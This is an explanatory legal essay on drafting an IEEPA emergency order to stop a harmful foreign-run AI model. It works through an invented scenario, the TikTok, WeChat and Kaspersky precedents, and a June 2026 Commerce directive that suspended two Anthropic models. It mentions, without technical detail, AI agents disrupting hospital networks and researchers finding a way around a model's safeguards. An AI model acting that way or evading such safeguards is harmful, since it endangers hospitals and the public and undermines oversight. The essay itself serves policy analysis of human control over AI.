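# Drafting an emergency economic order under IEEPA to stop a dangerous AI deployment

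## The statute and the crisis the order is written for

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 United States federal law, lets the President restrict dealings in property during a national emergency if a foreign country or foreign national has an interest in that property. It is best known as the legal basis for American economic sanctions. The Act is codified in the *International Emergency Economic Powers* chapter of the United States Code (50 U.S.C. § 1701 et seq.).

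The President would issue the draft order under this Act as an executive order, which is a written directive with legal force. It is for an acute crisis in which an AI model already in use is causing serious harm and the operator, the company that runs the model and controls access to it, has not stopped the harm.

*The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, 2024) traces IEEPA to the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, a wartime law that Congress extended to peacetime emergencies in the 1930s and Presidents relied on heavily during the Cold War. In the 1970s, congressional committees found that one declared emergency or another had been in force for over four decades. To limit such powers, Congress enacted two laws, the National Emergencies Act in 1976 and IEEPA in 1977. Presidents first used IEEPA against foreign states and later against groups and individuals,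 including people engaged in malicious cyber activity, so an order aimed at one company is not unusual. By January 15, 2024, Presidents had declared 69 emergencies citing IEEPA, and 39 were still in effect.

### From declaration to penalty

Before using IEEPA's powers, the President must declare a national emergency over a particular threat whose source is wholly or substantially outside the United States. The President may then use those powers only against that threat, and a new threat requires a new declaration. The declaration and the restrictions are usually in one document, with the declaration in the opening paragraphs and the prohibitions in the numbered sections that follow. Section 1703 requires the President to consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance", send it a report immediately after acting, and report again at least every six months. The emergency lapses on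 its anniversary unless the President continues it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Economic Sanctions*. A presidential proclamation or a joint resolution of Congress can end it sooner.

A clause near the end of an order delegates the President's powers to a cabinet secretary, most often the Secretary of the Treasury. The Treasury Secretary acts through the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury office that administers most IEEPA sanctions. OFAC then writes regulations for the program, and later Presidents can add to it. For example, OFAC's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025) cites six executive orders, issued from 2008 to 2017, as authority for the North Korea program.

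Presidents have also delegated IEEPA powers to the Secretary of Commerce, notably in the orders against foreign apps and software that began in 2019. Commerce separately runs the export controls on advanced chips, and its officials know the hardware and cloud industries better than a sanctions office does. The draft order gives the powers to the Treasury and has Commerce advise it on which machines, accounts and software matter. Splitting the powers between the two departments would be defensible, but a hospital that urgently needed permission would then have to ask both.

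OFAC works mostly through designation and blocking. Designation means naming a person or company as subject to the order's restrictions. OFAC then usually blocks, or freezes, the target's property, so the target still owns it but nobody may deal in it without a license. An order can also name its first targets itself, so OFAC does not have to designate them separately on the first day.

Licenses permit transactions that the order would otherwise prohibit. A general license is published and covers a whole class of transactions, and anyone who meets its terms may use it without applying. A specific license permits one applicant to carry out stated transactions. Both are based on section 1702, under which the President acts "by means of instructions, licenses, or otherwise". A drafter can therefore write a very broad prohibition and issue exceptions to it on the same day.

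Anyone who breaches the order or the conditions of a license faces penalties. OFAC handles civil enforcement and can issue penalty notices, negotiate settlements and refer matters to the Justice Department, as the Treasury Department's *Penalties and Findings of Violation* provides for one of its programs.

### The crisis

The scenario is an invention, and so are its companies and figures. It supplies the worked examples for every clause of the draft order.

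Operator F, a company organized and based abroad, operates a large AI model called Model M. Outsiders have used the model to build agents, which are programs in which the model acts on computers by itself for long stretches. These agents are disrupting hospital and utility networks in the United States, and Operator F either will not or cannot stop them. The government does not know which, and it must issue an order in the first hours without waiting to find out.

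Operator F runs Model M on 12,000 specialized processors called accelerators. It rents 8,000 of them from Cloud C, an American cloud provider with data centers in the United States, and owns the other 4,000, which are abroad. Operator F has 3,000 American business customers, including 40 hospitals. It also owns 60% of Reseller R, an American company that sells access to Model M and has a copy of its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough processors, owned or rented, can run the model.

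An order can work quickly on the two thirds of Operator F's compute that Cloud C, an American company, hosts on American soil. If Cloud C shut that compute off, Operator F would still have the remaining third, 4,000 accelerators, and could choose what to run on them. It might drop its paying American customers and keep the agents running. Cloud C's shutdown also wouldn't affect the copy at Reseller R.

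### Verbs, property and foreign interest

Nearly everything in the draft order depends on one sentence, 50 U.S.C. 1702(a)(1)(B). It has a list of verbs, a list of things people do with property, a condition about foreign interest and a condition about jurisdiction.

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA gives no power to impose tariffs. The majority counted nine verbs in the statute and held that each authorizes a distinct action. Justice Kagan, writing separately, paired them with eleven objects, such as "acquisition", "use", "transfer" and "importation", and counted 99 actions a President could take. She also cited the 1977 Senate report, which summarized the list as a power "to control or freeze property transactions where a foreign interest is involved".

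The Act does not define the verbs, so the right-hand column below applies their ordinary meaning to the scenario.

| Verbs in 1702(a)(1)(B) | What an order can do with them | Example from the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| investigate | Demand facts about property and dealings | Cloud C must report every account that Operator F controls |
| block during the pendency of an investigation | Freeze property while officials establish the facts | Operator F's shares in Reseller R stay where they are |
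| regulate | Allow dealings on conditions | A hospital may keep using Model M under stated safeguards |
| direct and compel | Require an act | Cloud C must shut down Operator F's running copies of Model M |
| nullify, void | Strip a dealing of legal effect | A transfer of the weights made in breach of the order has no legal force |
| prevent or prohibit | Forbid an act | Nobody in the United States may rent compute to Operator F |

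The statute limits "block" to the pendency of an investigation, so a freeze meant to last longer is safer if it also rests on "prevent or prohibit". A freeze alone can also obstruct the shutdown. If Operator F's rented machines and stored files are blocked property, switching off the machines or moving the files to isolated storage is arguably a dealing in that property, and a cautious lawyer at Cloud C could insist on a license before anyone touches them. Forbidding Cloud C to serve Operator F makes continued service unlawful but doesn't tell an engineer to do anything in particular. The draft order therefore needs both "direct and compel" and "prohibit" for the compute.

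Whichever verb the order relies on, the action must involve "any property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest". IEEPA's main power does not apply without this foreign interest, but any interest is enough, even one short of full ownership. Cloud C owns its 8,000 accelerators, but Operator F has a contractual right to use them, has files stored on them, and may have a prepaid balance. Operator F's property also includes the money American customers owe it and its 60% stake in Reseller R. Its interest in the copy of the weights at Reseller R is less clear. If Reseller R holds the copy under a license from Operator F, Operator F plainly keeps an interest in it. If Reseller R had bought the copy outright, the government would have to argue that Operator F's shareholding gives it an interest.

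The sentence ends by limiting the powers to people or property under American jurisdiction. Sanctions practice uses the term "US person" for the people covered, meaning a US citizen or permanent resident, a company organized under US law, or anyone in the United States. Cloud C, Reseller R and all 3,000 customers are US persons. Operator F is not, and its 4,000 accelerators abroad are not property within American jurisdiction. An order can forbid US persons to repair the accelerators, supply them or send them software, but it cannot switch them off.

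Several neighboring provisions are useful to a drafter:

- Section 1702(a)(1)(A) covers payments through banks in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest, which would catch the customers' monthly fees.
- Section 1702(a)(2) lets the President require any person to keep records and to furnish information under oath about the transactions and property concerned. In the first hours this may be worth as much as the prohibitions, because nobody in the government yet knows how many copies of the weights exist.
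- Section 1702(a)(3) discharges a person from an obligation to the extent that the person complied with the order, and it bars liability for anything done in good faith reliance on it. Cloud C would ordinarily breach its rental contract by cutting off a customer without notice. With this clause behind it, Cloud C can act before its lawyers have read the contract.

Section 1702(a)(1)(C) also lets the President confiscate foreign property and take title to it, but only during armed hostilities or after a foreign attack on the United States. The owner must have planned, authorized, aided or taken part in the hostilities or attack. The draft order does not use this power. Failing to stop agents that other people built is far from planning an attack, and the order can work without taking ownership of Operator F's property.

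Section 1702(b) bars the President from using IEEPA to regulate or prohibit four things: personal communications that transfer nothing of value; donations of articles such as food, clothing and medicine to relieve human suffering, unless the President makes certain findings; the import or export of information and informational materials; and transactions ordinarily incident to travel. The informational-materials exemption, in 1702(b)(3), complicates an order about AI because it applies "regardless of format or medium of transmission" and model weights are a computer file.

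### Penalties

Section 1705 makes it unlawful to violate an order, regulation or license under the Act, to attempt or conspire to do so, or to cause someone else's violation. The statute sets the maximum civil penalty at the greater of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction. OFAC raised the fixed amount to $377,700 for inflation in January 2025. That amount still applies in 2026 because a government shutdown prevented production of the October 2025 price index, which the yearly adjustment requires. In the memorandum *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, White House budget director Vought (2026) told agencies to keep their 2025 levels. The law firm Baker McKenzie's note *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* lists OFAC's sanctions penalties among those affected by the cancellation.

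Criminal liability requires a willful violation. The maximum is a fine of $1,000,000 and, for a natural person, 20 years in prison.

Suppose that a week after the order is signed, Cloud C accepts $10 million from Operator F for another month of accelerator time. The maximum civil penalty is $20 million, because twice the value of the transaction is far above the fixed amount. Under OFAC's enforcement guidelines, the base penalty depends on whether the case is egregious and whether the company reported itself. In an egregious case, the base penalty is the full $20 million, or $10 million if Cloud C reported itself. In an ordinary case, it is at most $377,700, or $188,850 with self-reporting. A large provider could easily pay the lower amounts, so the deterrent is the penalty for egregious cases and the personal liability of executives who decide to continue the service.

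For small customers, by contrast, the penalty can far exceed the price of the service. A hospital that pays $2,000 a month for Model M risks a civil penalty of up to $377,700 for a single payment, nearly 190 times the fee, even if the violation is not willful. A hospital lawyer who is unsure whether a license covers the hospital will advise switching the service off, so unclear drafting could cut off users the government meant to spare. A fine on Operator F, a foreign company, would be hard to collect except from its assets in the United States, which the order will already have frozen.

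### The three aims

Every clause of the draft order is judged against three aims: stopping the model within hours, keeping dependent services running, and surviving a court hearing.

Stopping the model within hours of signature means, at a minimum, that Operator F can no longer run Model M on Cloud C's 8,000 accelerators, and that the copy at Reseller R can no longer run for the agents or be transferred elsewhere. The 4,000 accelerators abroad limit what any order can achieve, and a clause that depends on Operator F's goodwill does not count toward meeting this standard.

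A dependent service is one that people rely on and that would fail, or become dangerous, if Model M became unavailable without a replacement. The 40 hospitals are the obvious cases, though some of the other 2,960 customers may run services that matter just as much. A hospital might be a victim of the agents and a customer of Operator F in the same week. Maintaining these services will sometimes require keeping part of Model M running under someone else's control, which conflicts directly with the first aim.

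Operator F, Reseller R or a customer can ask a federal judge to suspend the order before trial, and the government will then have to show that each restriction fits the words of the Act. Section 1702(c) allows the government to give the judge classified evidence privately. This can help prove the threat, but not that the statute authorizes a particular clause. The clause "No person in the United States may run Model M" would be the fastest to write and the easiest for Cloud C to obey. However, it would also apply to an American company running a copy in which no foreigner has any interest, and IEEPA's main power does not reach that copy. The order could instead forbid US persons to supply compute to Operator F or to deal in property in which Operator F has an interest. That clause takes longer to read and leaves the American company's copy running, but the government can defend it word by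 word from section 1702.

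## Orders against apps and software, 2019 to 2024

Between 2019 and 2024, the US government used IEEPA against three foreign software products that Americans were already using: the video app TikTok, the messaging app WeChat and Kaspersky's antivirus software. Federal judges blocked the restrictions on the two apps before any took effect. The restrictions on Kaspersky took effect, and the company left the American market. All three actions rested on an emergency that President Trump declared in May 2019.

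### Executive Order 13873 and the Commerce review

Executive Order 13873, *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (Federal Register, 2019), names no company or country. It prohibits the "acquisition, importation, transfer, installation, dealing in, or use" of information and communications technology, but only if a foreign country or national has an interest in the property and the Secretary of Commerce makes two findings. The Secretary must find that the supplier is under the authority of a "foreign adversary", and that the transaction poses a serious risk of sabotage to American communications technology, a serious risk of catastrophic effects on critical infrastructure or the digital economy, or some other unacceptable risk to national security or to Americans' safety.

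Some of its wording is worth copying. The order counts a foreign interest that exists "through an interest in a contract for the provision of the technology or service". If the draft order used this phrase, Cloud C's lawyers would see at once that the government regards Operator F's rental contract as a sufficient foreign interest. The phrase would state openly how the President reads the words "any interest", but it could not extend the statute's reach. The order also lets Commerce direct "the timing and manner of the cessation" of a prohibited transaction. With the same power, an official could tell Cloud C to shut down the agents' copies of Model M first and the hospitals' copies last.

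The foreign adversary test fits the scenario poorly. The order defines a foreign adversary as a foreign government or private person engaged in a long-term pattern or serious instances of conduct significantly adverse to American security. When Commerce wrote rules under the order in January 2021, it listed China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Maduro regime in Venezuela. Operator F might be based in Canada or France, and it might be incompetent rather than hostile. IEEPA does not require a foreign adversary, so the draft order leaves the term out.

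The order gave Commerce 150 days to write its rules, and Commerce took 20 months. Under the 2021 rules, Commerce reviews a transaction, consults other departments and sends the parties an initial determination. The parties have 30 days to respond or propose safeguards. Commerce then consults again and issues a final determination, which can prohibit the transaction, allow it or allow it on conditions. The rules allow 180 days for the whole process, and the Secretary can extend it. This process gives the government a good record to show a judge, but it could not stop Model M within hours.

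### The TikTok and WeChat orders

President Trump signed separate orders against the two apps on August 6, 2020, before those rules existed. Executive Order 13942, *Addressing the Threat Posed by TikTok* (Federal Register, 2020), covered TikTok and its Beijing-based owner, ByteDance. It found that TikTok's data collection could give the Chinese Communist Party access to Americans' personal information, and that the party could use the app for censorship and disinformation. Executive Order 13943 made similar findings about WeChat, owned by the Chinese company Tencent. Neither order declared a new emergency.

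Each order banned certain transactions from the 45th day but left the Secretary of Commerce to identify them at the end of those 45 days. For six weeks, companies knew that a prohibition was coming but not what it would cover. The WeChat order also contained a finding that advance notice would make its measures useless because people can move funds instantly, which is hard to reconcile with a 45-day wait. WeChat's users had filed their lawsuit by the 15th day.

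Commerce issued both lists on September 18. The TikTok list is *Identification of Prohibited Transactions To Implement Executive Order 13942* (Federal Register, 2020), and the WeChat list is *Identification of Prohibited Transactions to Implement Executive Order 13943* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2020). They share five prohibitions, and the WeChat list adds a sixth on payments. The middle column below shows what each prohibition would have done to the app, and the last column gives its nearest equivalent in the scenario.

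| What Commerce prohibited | Effect on the app | Nearest equivalent for Model M |
|---|---|---|
| Distributing the app or its updates through an app store | New users cannot install it; existing users keep an aging copy that receives no repairs | Reseller R signing up new customers |
| Internet hosting in the United States | The app loses the American servers that store its content and run its functions | Cloud C's 8,000 accelerators |
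| Content delivery services | Videos no longer load from copies stored near the user, so they start late and stall | Slight, because a model generates each answer afresh |
| Directly arranged internet transit and peering (links between networks) | Traffic has to take longer and less reliable routes | Network links between US customers and the 4,000 accelerators abroad |
| Use of the app's code, functions or services in other software | Other programs lose the features they borrow from the app | Hospital software that sends requests to Model M |
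| Payment services through the app (WeChat only) | Users can no longer send or receive money in it | None, because customers pay Operator F outside the model |

The app-store ban would have left installed apps working for a while. The hosting ban would have done the most damage, though a company with servers abroad could have kept a slow version running. Operator F is in the same position.

All the WeChat prohibitions and the TikTok app-store ban were due to take effect on September 20. Commerce moved the app-store ban to September 27 after the President approved a deal involving Oracle and Walmart, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Implementation of Department of Commerce Prohibitions on Transactions Related to TikTok* (2020). The other four TikTok prohibitions were due to take effect on November 12, which was also ByteDance's deadline for selling TikTok's American business under another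 presidential order.

Commerce wrote both lists to apply only to dealings between businesses. Users could still legally exchange messages and videos if the app worked. But Steptoe's *US Commerce Department Identifies Prohibited Transactions Involving WeChat and TikTok* quotes the department's announcement, which described the purpose as "eliminating access to these applications". The Secretary also told reporters that WeChat would be shut down in the United States "for all practical purposes". Government lawyers then had to defend the lists as limited business measures despite these statements.

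### The lawsuits

The injunctions came quickly. The table counts days from September 18, when Commerce issued the lists.

| Ruling | Who sued | Days from the list to the injunction | Ground that won | What the judge blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump*, September 19 | A nonprofit formed for the purpose, with individual and business users | 1 (29 from the filing of the suit) | First Amendment | All six WeChat prohibitions |
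| *TikTok v. Trump*, September 27 | TikTok and ByteDance | 9 (they sued on the day of the list) | IEEPA's exemptions | The app-store ban |
| *Marland v. Trump*, October 30 | TikTok users | 42 | IEEPA's informational-materials exemption | All the TikTok prohibitions |
| *TikTok v. Trump*, December 7 | TikTok and ByteDance | 80 | IEEPA and the Administrative Procedure Act | All the TikTok prohibitions |

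In *U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump* (2020), Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted WeChat users a preliminary injunction after finding that their First Amendment claim raised "serious questions." This standard is lower than a likelihood of winning, and courts in that region accept it when the side seeking the injunction faces much greater hardship. Many of WeChat's 19 million regular American users had no substitute, because China blocks Western apps and many users have limited English. Beeler also pointed to narrower measures, such as barring WeChat from government devices.

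Her opinion devotes a page to one of the plaintiffs, Elaine Peng, whose nonprofit provided mental-health services over WeChat to more than 400 people, most of them elderly or with little English. The organization kept medical information and chat histories in the app and knew of no way to move them. It had once used the app's location sharing to prevent a suicide. The harm Peng described was specific and would begin the next day. On the government's side, the judge found considerable evidence about Chinese technology in general but only "modest" evidence about WeChat.

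The 40 hospitals in the scenario could give a court the same kind of testimony. If the draft order cuts them off on the first night, they become the plaintiffs most helpful to Operator F. Protecting them in the order is therefore a legal precaution as well as a humanitarian one. The evidence also has to be specific. Logs that connect Model M's agents to particular hospital outages would address the judge's complaint, but a finding that foreign AI models threaten American networks would probably be received the way the general evidence about China was.

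Judge Carl Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia made the same complaint in the first of two opinions in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020). He accepted that China posed a significant threat but found the evidence about TikTok "less substantial". He weighed this against the harm to TikTok, which had been adding 424,000 American users a day, and accepted that people who leave a social network seldom return. On September 27 he enjoined the app-store ban, hours before it was due to take effect. He did not yet block the other four prohibitions, because they were more than six weeks away and so did not threaten immediate harm. Staggered dates can narrow a first injunction in this way, but here they gave the government only a little more time. TikTok users obtained an injunction against all the prohibitions on October 30, and the U.S. Department of Commerce published a notice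 of it.

Judge Nichols then blocked all the prohibitions himself in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump*, a December 2020 opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. This time he added a ground under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that governs how federal agencies make decisions. The law firm Wiley, in *Another Court Loss for President's TikTok Ban, Questions Loom About the Future*, summarizes the defect as a failure to consider viable alternatives. Commerce had concluded in an internal memorandum that only a complete sale could remove the risk.

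Two steps can reduce this exposure. First, officials can record, even in a page written overnight, which lesser measures they considered and why each would fail. For Model M, these might include blocking the agents' accounts or asking Operator F to act. Second, the President can put the main prohibitions in the order itself. The Administrative Procedure Act does not treat the President as an agency, so these prohibitions are less open to this claim than a list left to a department. Including them in the order would also have avoided the six-week wait for a definition.

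### The exemptions that defeated the TikTok list

Section 1702(b) begins by stating that the President's authority "does not include the authority to regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly" certain things. Two of them decided the TikTok cases:

- **Personal communications, 1702(b)(1).** The exemption covers "any postal, telegraphic, telephonic, or other personal communication" that does not involve "a transfer of anything of value".
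- **Informational materials, 1702(b)(3).** The exemption covers importing from or exporting to any country "any information or informational materials", and it applies "whether commercial or otherwise, regardless of format or medium of transmission". The statute gives examples without limiting the exemption to them. They include works such as publications, films, posters, photographs and artworks; formats such as phonograph records, microfilms, tapes, compact disks and CD ROMs; and news wire feeds. Exports that certain export-control laws restrict remain outside the exemption, and so do acts that the Espionage Act prohibits.

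The personal-communications exemption has been in IEEPA since 1977. Congress added the informational-materials exemption in 1988, after customs seizures of magazines and books from embargoed countries. In 1994 it added newer media and the wording about format, according to the District Court for the District of Columbia. Congress had items like Cuban posters in mind, but the wording also describes a video app fairly well.

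In September, Judge Nichols first noted that TikTok users exchange films, photographs, art and news across borders, all of which are on the statute's list of exempt materials or close to it. The government replied that it had only forbidden businesses to serve TikTok and had not regulated the videos themselves. But the statute also forbids indirect regulation, and the judge found that the purpose and effect of the prohibitions was to reduce the number of American users, eventually to zero. He also observed that Congress had protected "commercial" informational materials, a word that would have no effect if the government could escape the exemption by regulating only business transactions.

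The government argued that the exemption for personal communications did not apply because TikTok gains something from every message, so each one transfers a thing of value. The judge answered that the postal service also gains something from every letter, so the exemption would protect nothing if that were enough.

The decision in *Marland v. Trump* also rests on the word "indirectly". According to the summary by the District Court for the District of Columbia, Judge Wendy Beetlestone held that a rule can regulate informational materials through its effect even if it does not mention them. She accepted that a merely tangential burden would not count, but found that stopping more than 100 million American users from sharing material with each other and with over 600 million people abroad was "in no way tangential".

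The government objected that these readings would create a zone in which IEEPA could not operate, even against a foreign power that came to dominate American data services. Judge Nichols agreed that there was "something to this argument" but could not find support for it in the text. The objection gave Jeydel and Egan (2021) their title, *An "IEEPA-Free Zone" for TikTok and other Chinese Mobile Applications?* The September ruling held that the statute, by its plain terms, could not be used in this way against this sort of company, a problem that better evidence about TikTok would not have fixed. An analysis in Lawfare pointed out that the ruling did not dismiss the security concern.

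The courts disagreed about the personal-communications exemption. The WeChat plaintiffs relied on it, but the District Court for the Northern District of California could not conclude that withdrawing support for the app prohibits personal communication. Eight days later, Judge Nichols accepted nearly the same argument for TikTok. All of these rulings are preliminary and come from trial courts, so no other judge has to follow them. The government appealed, but President Biden revoked the order against TikTok in June 2021 (Federal Register, 2021), and the appeals ended without a ruling on the exemptions. The government later acted against TikTok through an act of Congress, which IEEPA's exemptions do not limit. *Application of Protecting Americans From Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act to TikTok* (Federal Register, 2025) describes that law, which covers only apps that foreign adversaries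 control.

A drafter should still assume that a judge will look at an order's effect and read "indirectly" broadly. Some of Model M's customers use it to write letters or summarize foreign news, and an order whose stated purpose was to stop Americans from reading the model's output would conflict directly with the TikTok rulings. An order against agents that break into hospital networks has a different purpose, and would stop the letters and summaries only as a side effect. That difference may not be enough, because cutting off all 3,000 customers is hardly a tangential effect either.

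An argument that failed against TikTok might work against Model M. Under OFAC's rules for one sanctions program, the exemption doesn't cover material "not fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction. Judge Nichols set this aside because TikTok users can make a video elsewhere and post it afterward. A model's answer does not exist when a customer buys access, so the exclusion fits Model M's service much better than it fit TikTok. The weights already exist, so the exclusion wouldn't apply to them, and whether the exemption covers them is a separate question.

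### The Kaspersky determination

Kaspersky is a Russian cybersecurity company whose antivirus program ran on American home and office computers. In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned it from selling that software in the United States, in the first final determination under the review process based on Executive Order 13873. The case was numbered ICTS-2021-002, so the review probably began in 2021. The government had been building a record on Kaspersky since at least 2017, when it ordered federal agencies to remove the company's products.

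Commerce found that Kaspersky was subject to Russian jurisdiction and had to comply with Russian government demands. Antivirus software has administrator-level access to a computer because it has to read and delete files anywhere on it. Commerce concluded that Russia could exploit this access to collect sensitive data, and that the company could install malicious code or withhold updates at a critical moment. Other companies also built Kaspersky's code into their own products, so some customers did not know they had it. Kaspersky offered safeguards, but Commerce rejected them as inadequate.

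The determination came out on June 20 and had two main dates:

- From July 20, Kaspersky could not make new agreements with US persons for the covered products.
- From September 29, it could not supply antivirus updates or operate its cloud service, the Kaspersky Security Network, on Americans' computers. Resale of the software and its integration into other products also had to end by that date.

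Existing customers had just over three months to find a replacement. They could keep using the software after September 29 without penalty, though Commerce warned that they did so at their own risk. An antivirus program that cannot get updates on new viruses loses its value within weeks, so the government had little need to forbid its use.

Commerce also let Kaspersky keep selling threat intelligence, security training and advisory services that were purely informational or educational. These are the parts of its business closest to the exemption that defeated the TikTok list, and the government gave up almost nothing by leaving them out of the ban.

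Along with the ban, Commerce restricted exports to three Kaspersky companies, and the next day OFAC sanctioned 12 of the firm's executives, but not the company itself or its founder, Eugene Kaspersky. If OFAC had blocked the company, American customers would have needed permission even to download an update during the months-long grace period Commerce had just given them. The draft order involves the same choice. Designating Operator F on the first night would require issuing a license for the hospitals at the same time.

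Kaspersky said that the decision was based more on the geopolitical climate than on its products, and that it would pursue its legal options. In July it announced that it would close its American business and cut the jobs there. In September it moved American customers to UltraAV, another company's product, and some users reported that the new program had been installed without their approval. Commerce had warned that Kaspersky's software could install things on American machines, and the transfer showed that it could. In the scenario, Operator F might likewise move customers to another provider running the same weights, so an order that allows a handover should require the government to approve the new provider.

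### Why one set of restrictions held

The legal memorandum *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* lists IEEPA among the more promising powers for overseeing advanced AI. It does not estimate the odds that any of the powers it surveys would survive a lawsuit, because too much depends on how the government implements them. The difference between the TikTok and Kaspersky cases supports that caution. The restrictions on Kaspersky survived, but the company left the American market before a court had to rule on them, and its departure may reflect its prospects there more than the legality of the restrictions.

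The kind of product targeted probably mattered most. TikTok and WeChat exist so that people can communicate, and Judge Nichols stressed that TikTok was a medium of transmission closely tied to the protected material. Antivirus software doesn't carry conversations, and its customers could buy a replacement the same day, so nobody like Elaine Peng could describe a community losing its only channel of communication. The ban also applied mainly to the supplier, not to users.

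The procedure also made the order harder to challenge. Kaspersky had received an initial determination, answered it and proposed safeguards, and Commerce had explained why they would not work. A claim that Commerce had not considered alternatives, like the one that succeeded in December 2020, would have been much harder to make. But that record took years to build, and the phased dates, which let Kaspersky's software keep running until September, suited a danger that had not yet materialized. Commerce feared what Russia might do with the software later, whereas Model M's agents are already disrupting hospitals.

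The draft order can borrow the structure of the Kaspersky order and shorten its deadlines. Once the order was signed, nobody in the United States could enter a new contract with Operator F, and Cloud C would have to stop the agents' compute within hours. Ordinary customers would face no penalty for having used the model, and a hospital would have a stated date by which to stop using it. Commerce could rely on antivirus software becoming less effective without updates, but a copy of Model M at Reseller R would work just as well without them, so the order has to deal with that copy directly.

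## The June 2026 directive that took two AI models offline

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone the same evening, and most users did not get access back until July 1. No other US government order is known to have taken a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, out of service. The case is the closest parallel to the draft order, although Commerce relied on export controls, the rules on sending goods and technology abroad or sharing them with foreigners, rather than on IEEPA.

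### From the executive order to the shutdown

On June 2, President Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to design a voluntary framework under which developers could show the government a powerful model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing in that section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Section 5(a) preserves agencies' existing legal authority. The order therefore neither created nor removed any power to halt a model.

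Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had found a way around some of the safeguards. The fullest record of the next day is Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which relies largely on unnamed sources:

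- **Early on June 12.** Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, without success.
- **1 p.m.** The government telephoned and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but no details. This comes from a source at Anthropic.
- **About 5:30 p.m.** The written directive arrived. Anthropic gives the time as 5:21.
- **About 10 p.m.** Users lost access to Fable 5.

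Some accounts, including one by the law firm HSF Kramer, attribute the 90-minute deadline to the directive itself. If the Axios chronology is right, that deadline came by telephone and expired nearly three hours before the letter arrived. The models stayed online through the hours of persuasion and past the deadline, then went offline less than five hours after a signed letter that threatened penalties. Officials who want Cloud C to act within hours should have the signed order ready before they call.

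### The letter

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the directive. It required Anthropic to get an individual license before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. The requirement also covered "deemed exports". Export rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply.

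The directive was an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that runs export controls, usually sets license requirements in published rules that bind every exporter. It can also send a confidential letter notifying a single company that it now needs a license for a particular item, as it has done with the chipmaker Nvidia over sales to China. Bloomberg published the letter to Anthropic on June 16, and both Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identify it as an "is informed" letter.

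An "is informed" letter needs little preparation. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none, according to S&P Global (2026).

The directive barred access only for people who were neither US citizens nor lawful residents. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, and the order took effect at once, so it suspended access for everyone. American customers lost models that the directive allowed them to use. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that was testing the models at the time, also lost access. Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to let it collect citizenship data, which might help it distinguish between users if it receives a similar order.

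The draft order could easily go wrong in the same way. Cloud C knows which accelerators Operator F rents, but it probably can't see which running copies of Model M serve the agents and which serve hospitals. If the order told Cloud C to stop only the agents' copies, its engineers would be in Anthropic's position and would probably switch off all 8,000 accelerators. The order should instead identify its target by details Cloud C can look up in its own records, such as accounts and machines, and protect the hospitals through a license. It can also avoid sorting users by nationality, because IEEPA depends on who has an interest in the property, not on who is using the model.

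### The reason and the objections

Lutnick's stated reason was a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to the Reuters story in Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He gave no supporting facts, though Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive capabilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis. The Amazon report that had prompted the directive became public through the press and Anthropic. The two concerns are related, since a foreign intelligence service could exploit a weakness in the safeguards, but the government did not explain the connection.

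Officials also complained about Anthropic's attitude. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the directive by fixing the problem or pausing access. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that other officials said Anthropic had failed to "honor" the June 2 executive order. That complaint is weak because the order's framework was voluntary and agencies had not yet designed it. HSF Kramer also reports that Anthropic gave the government a preview of the model before release.

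Anthropic published its objections the same night in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that the letter contained no specific concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. According to Anthropic, the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people on these grounds would set a standard that, if applied to everyone, would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

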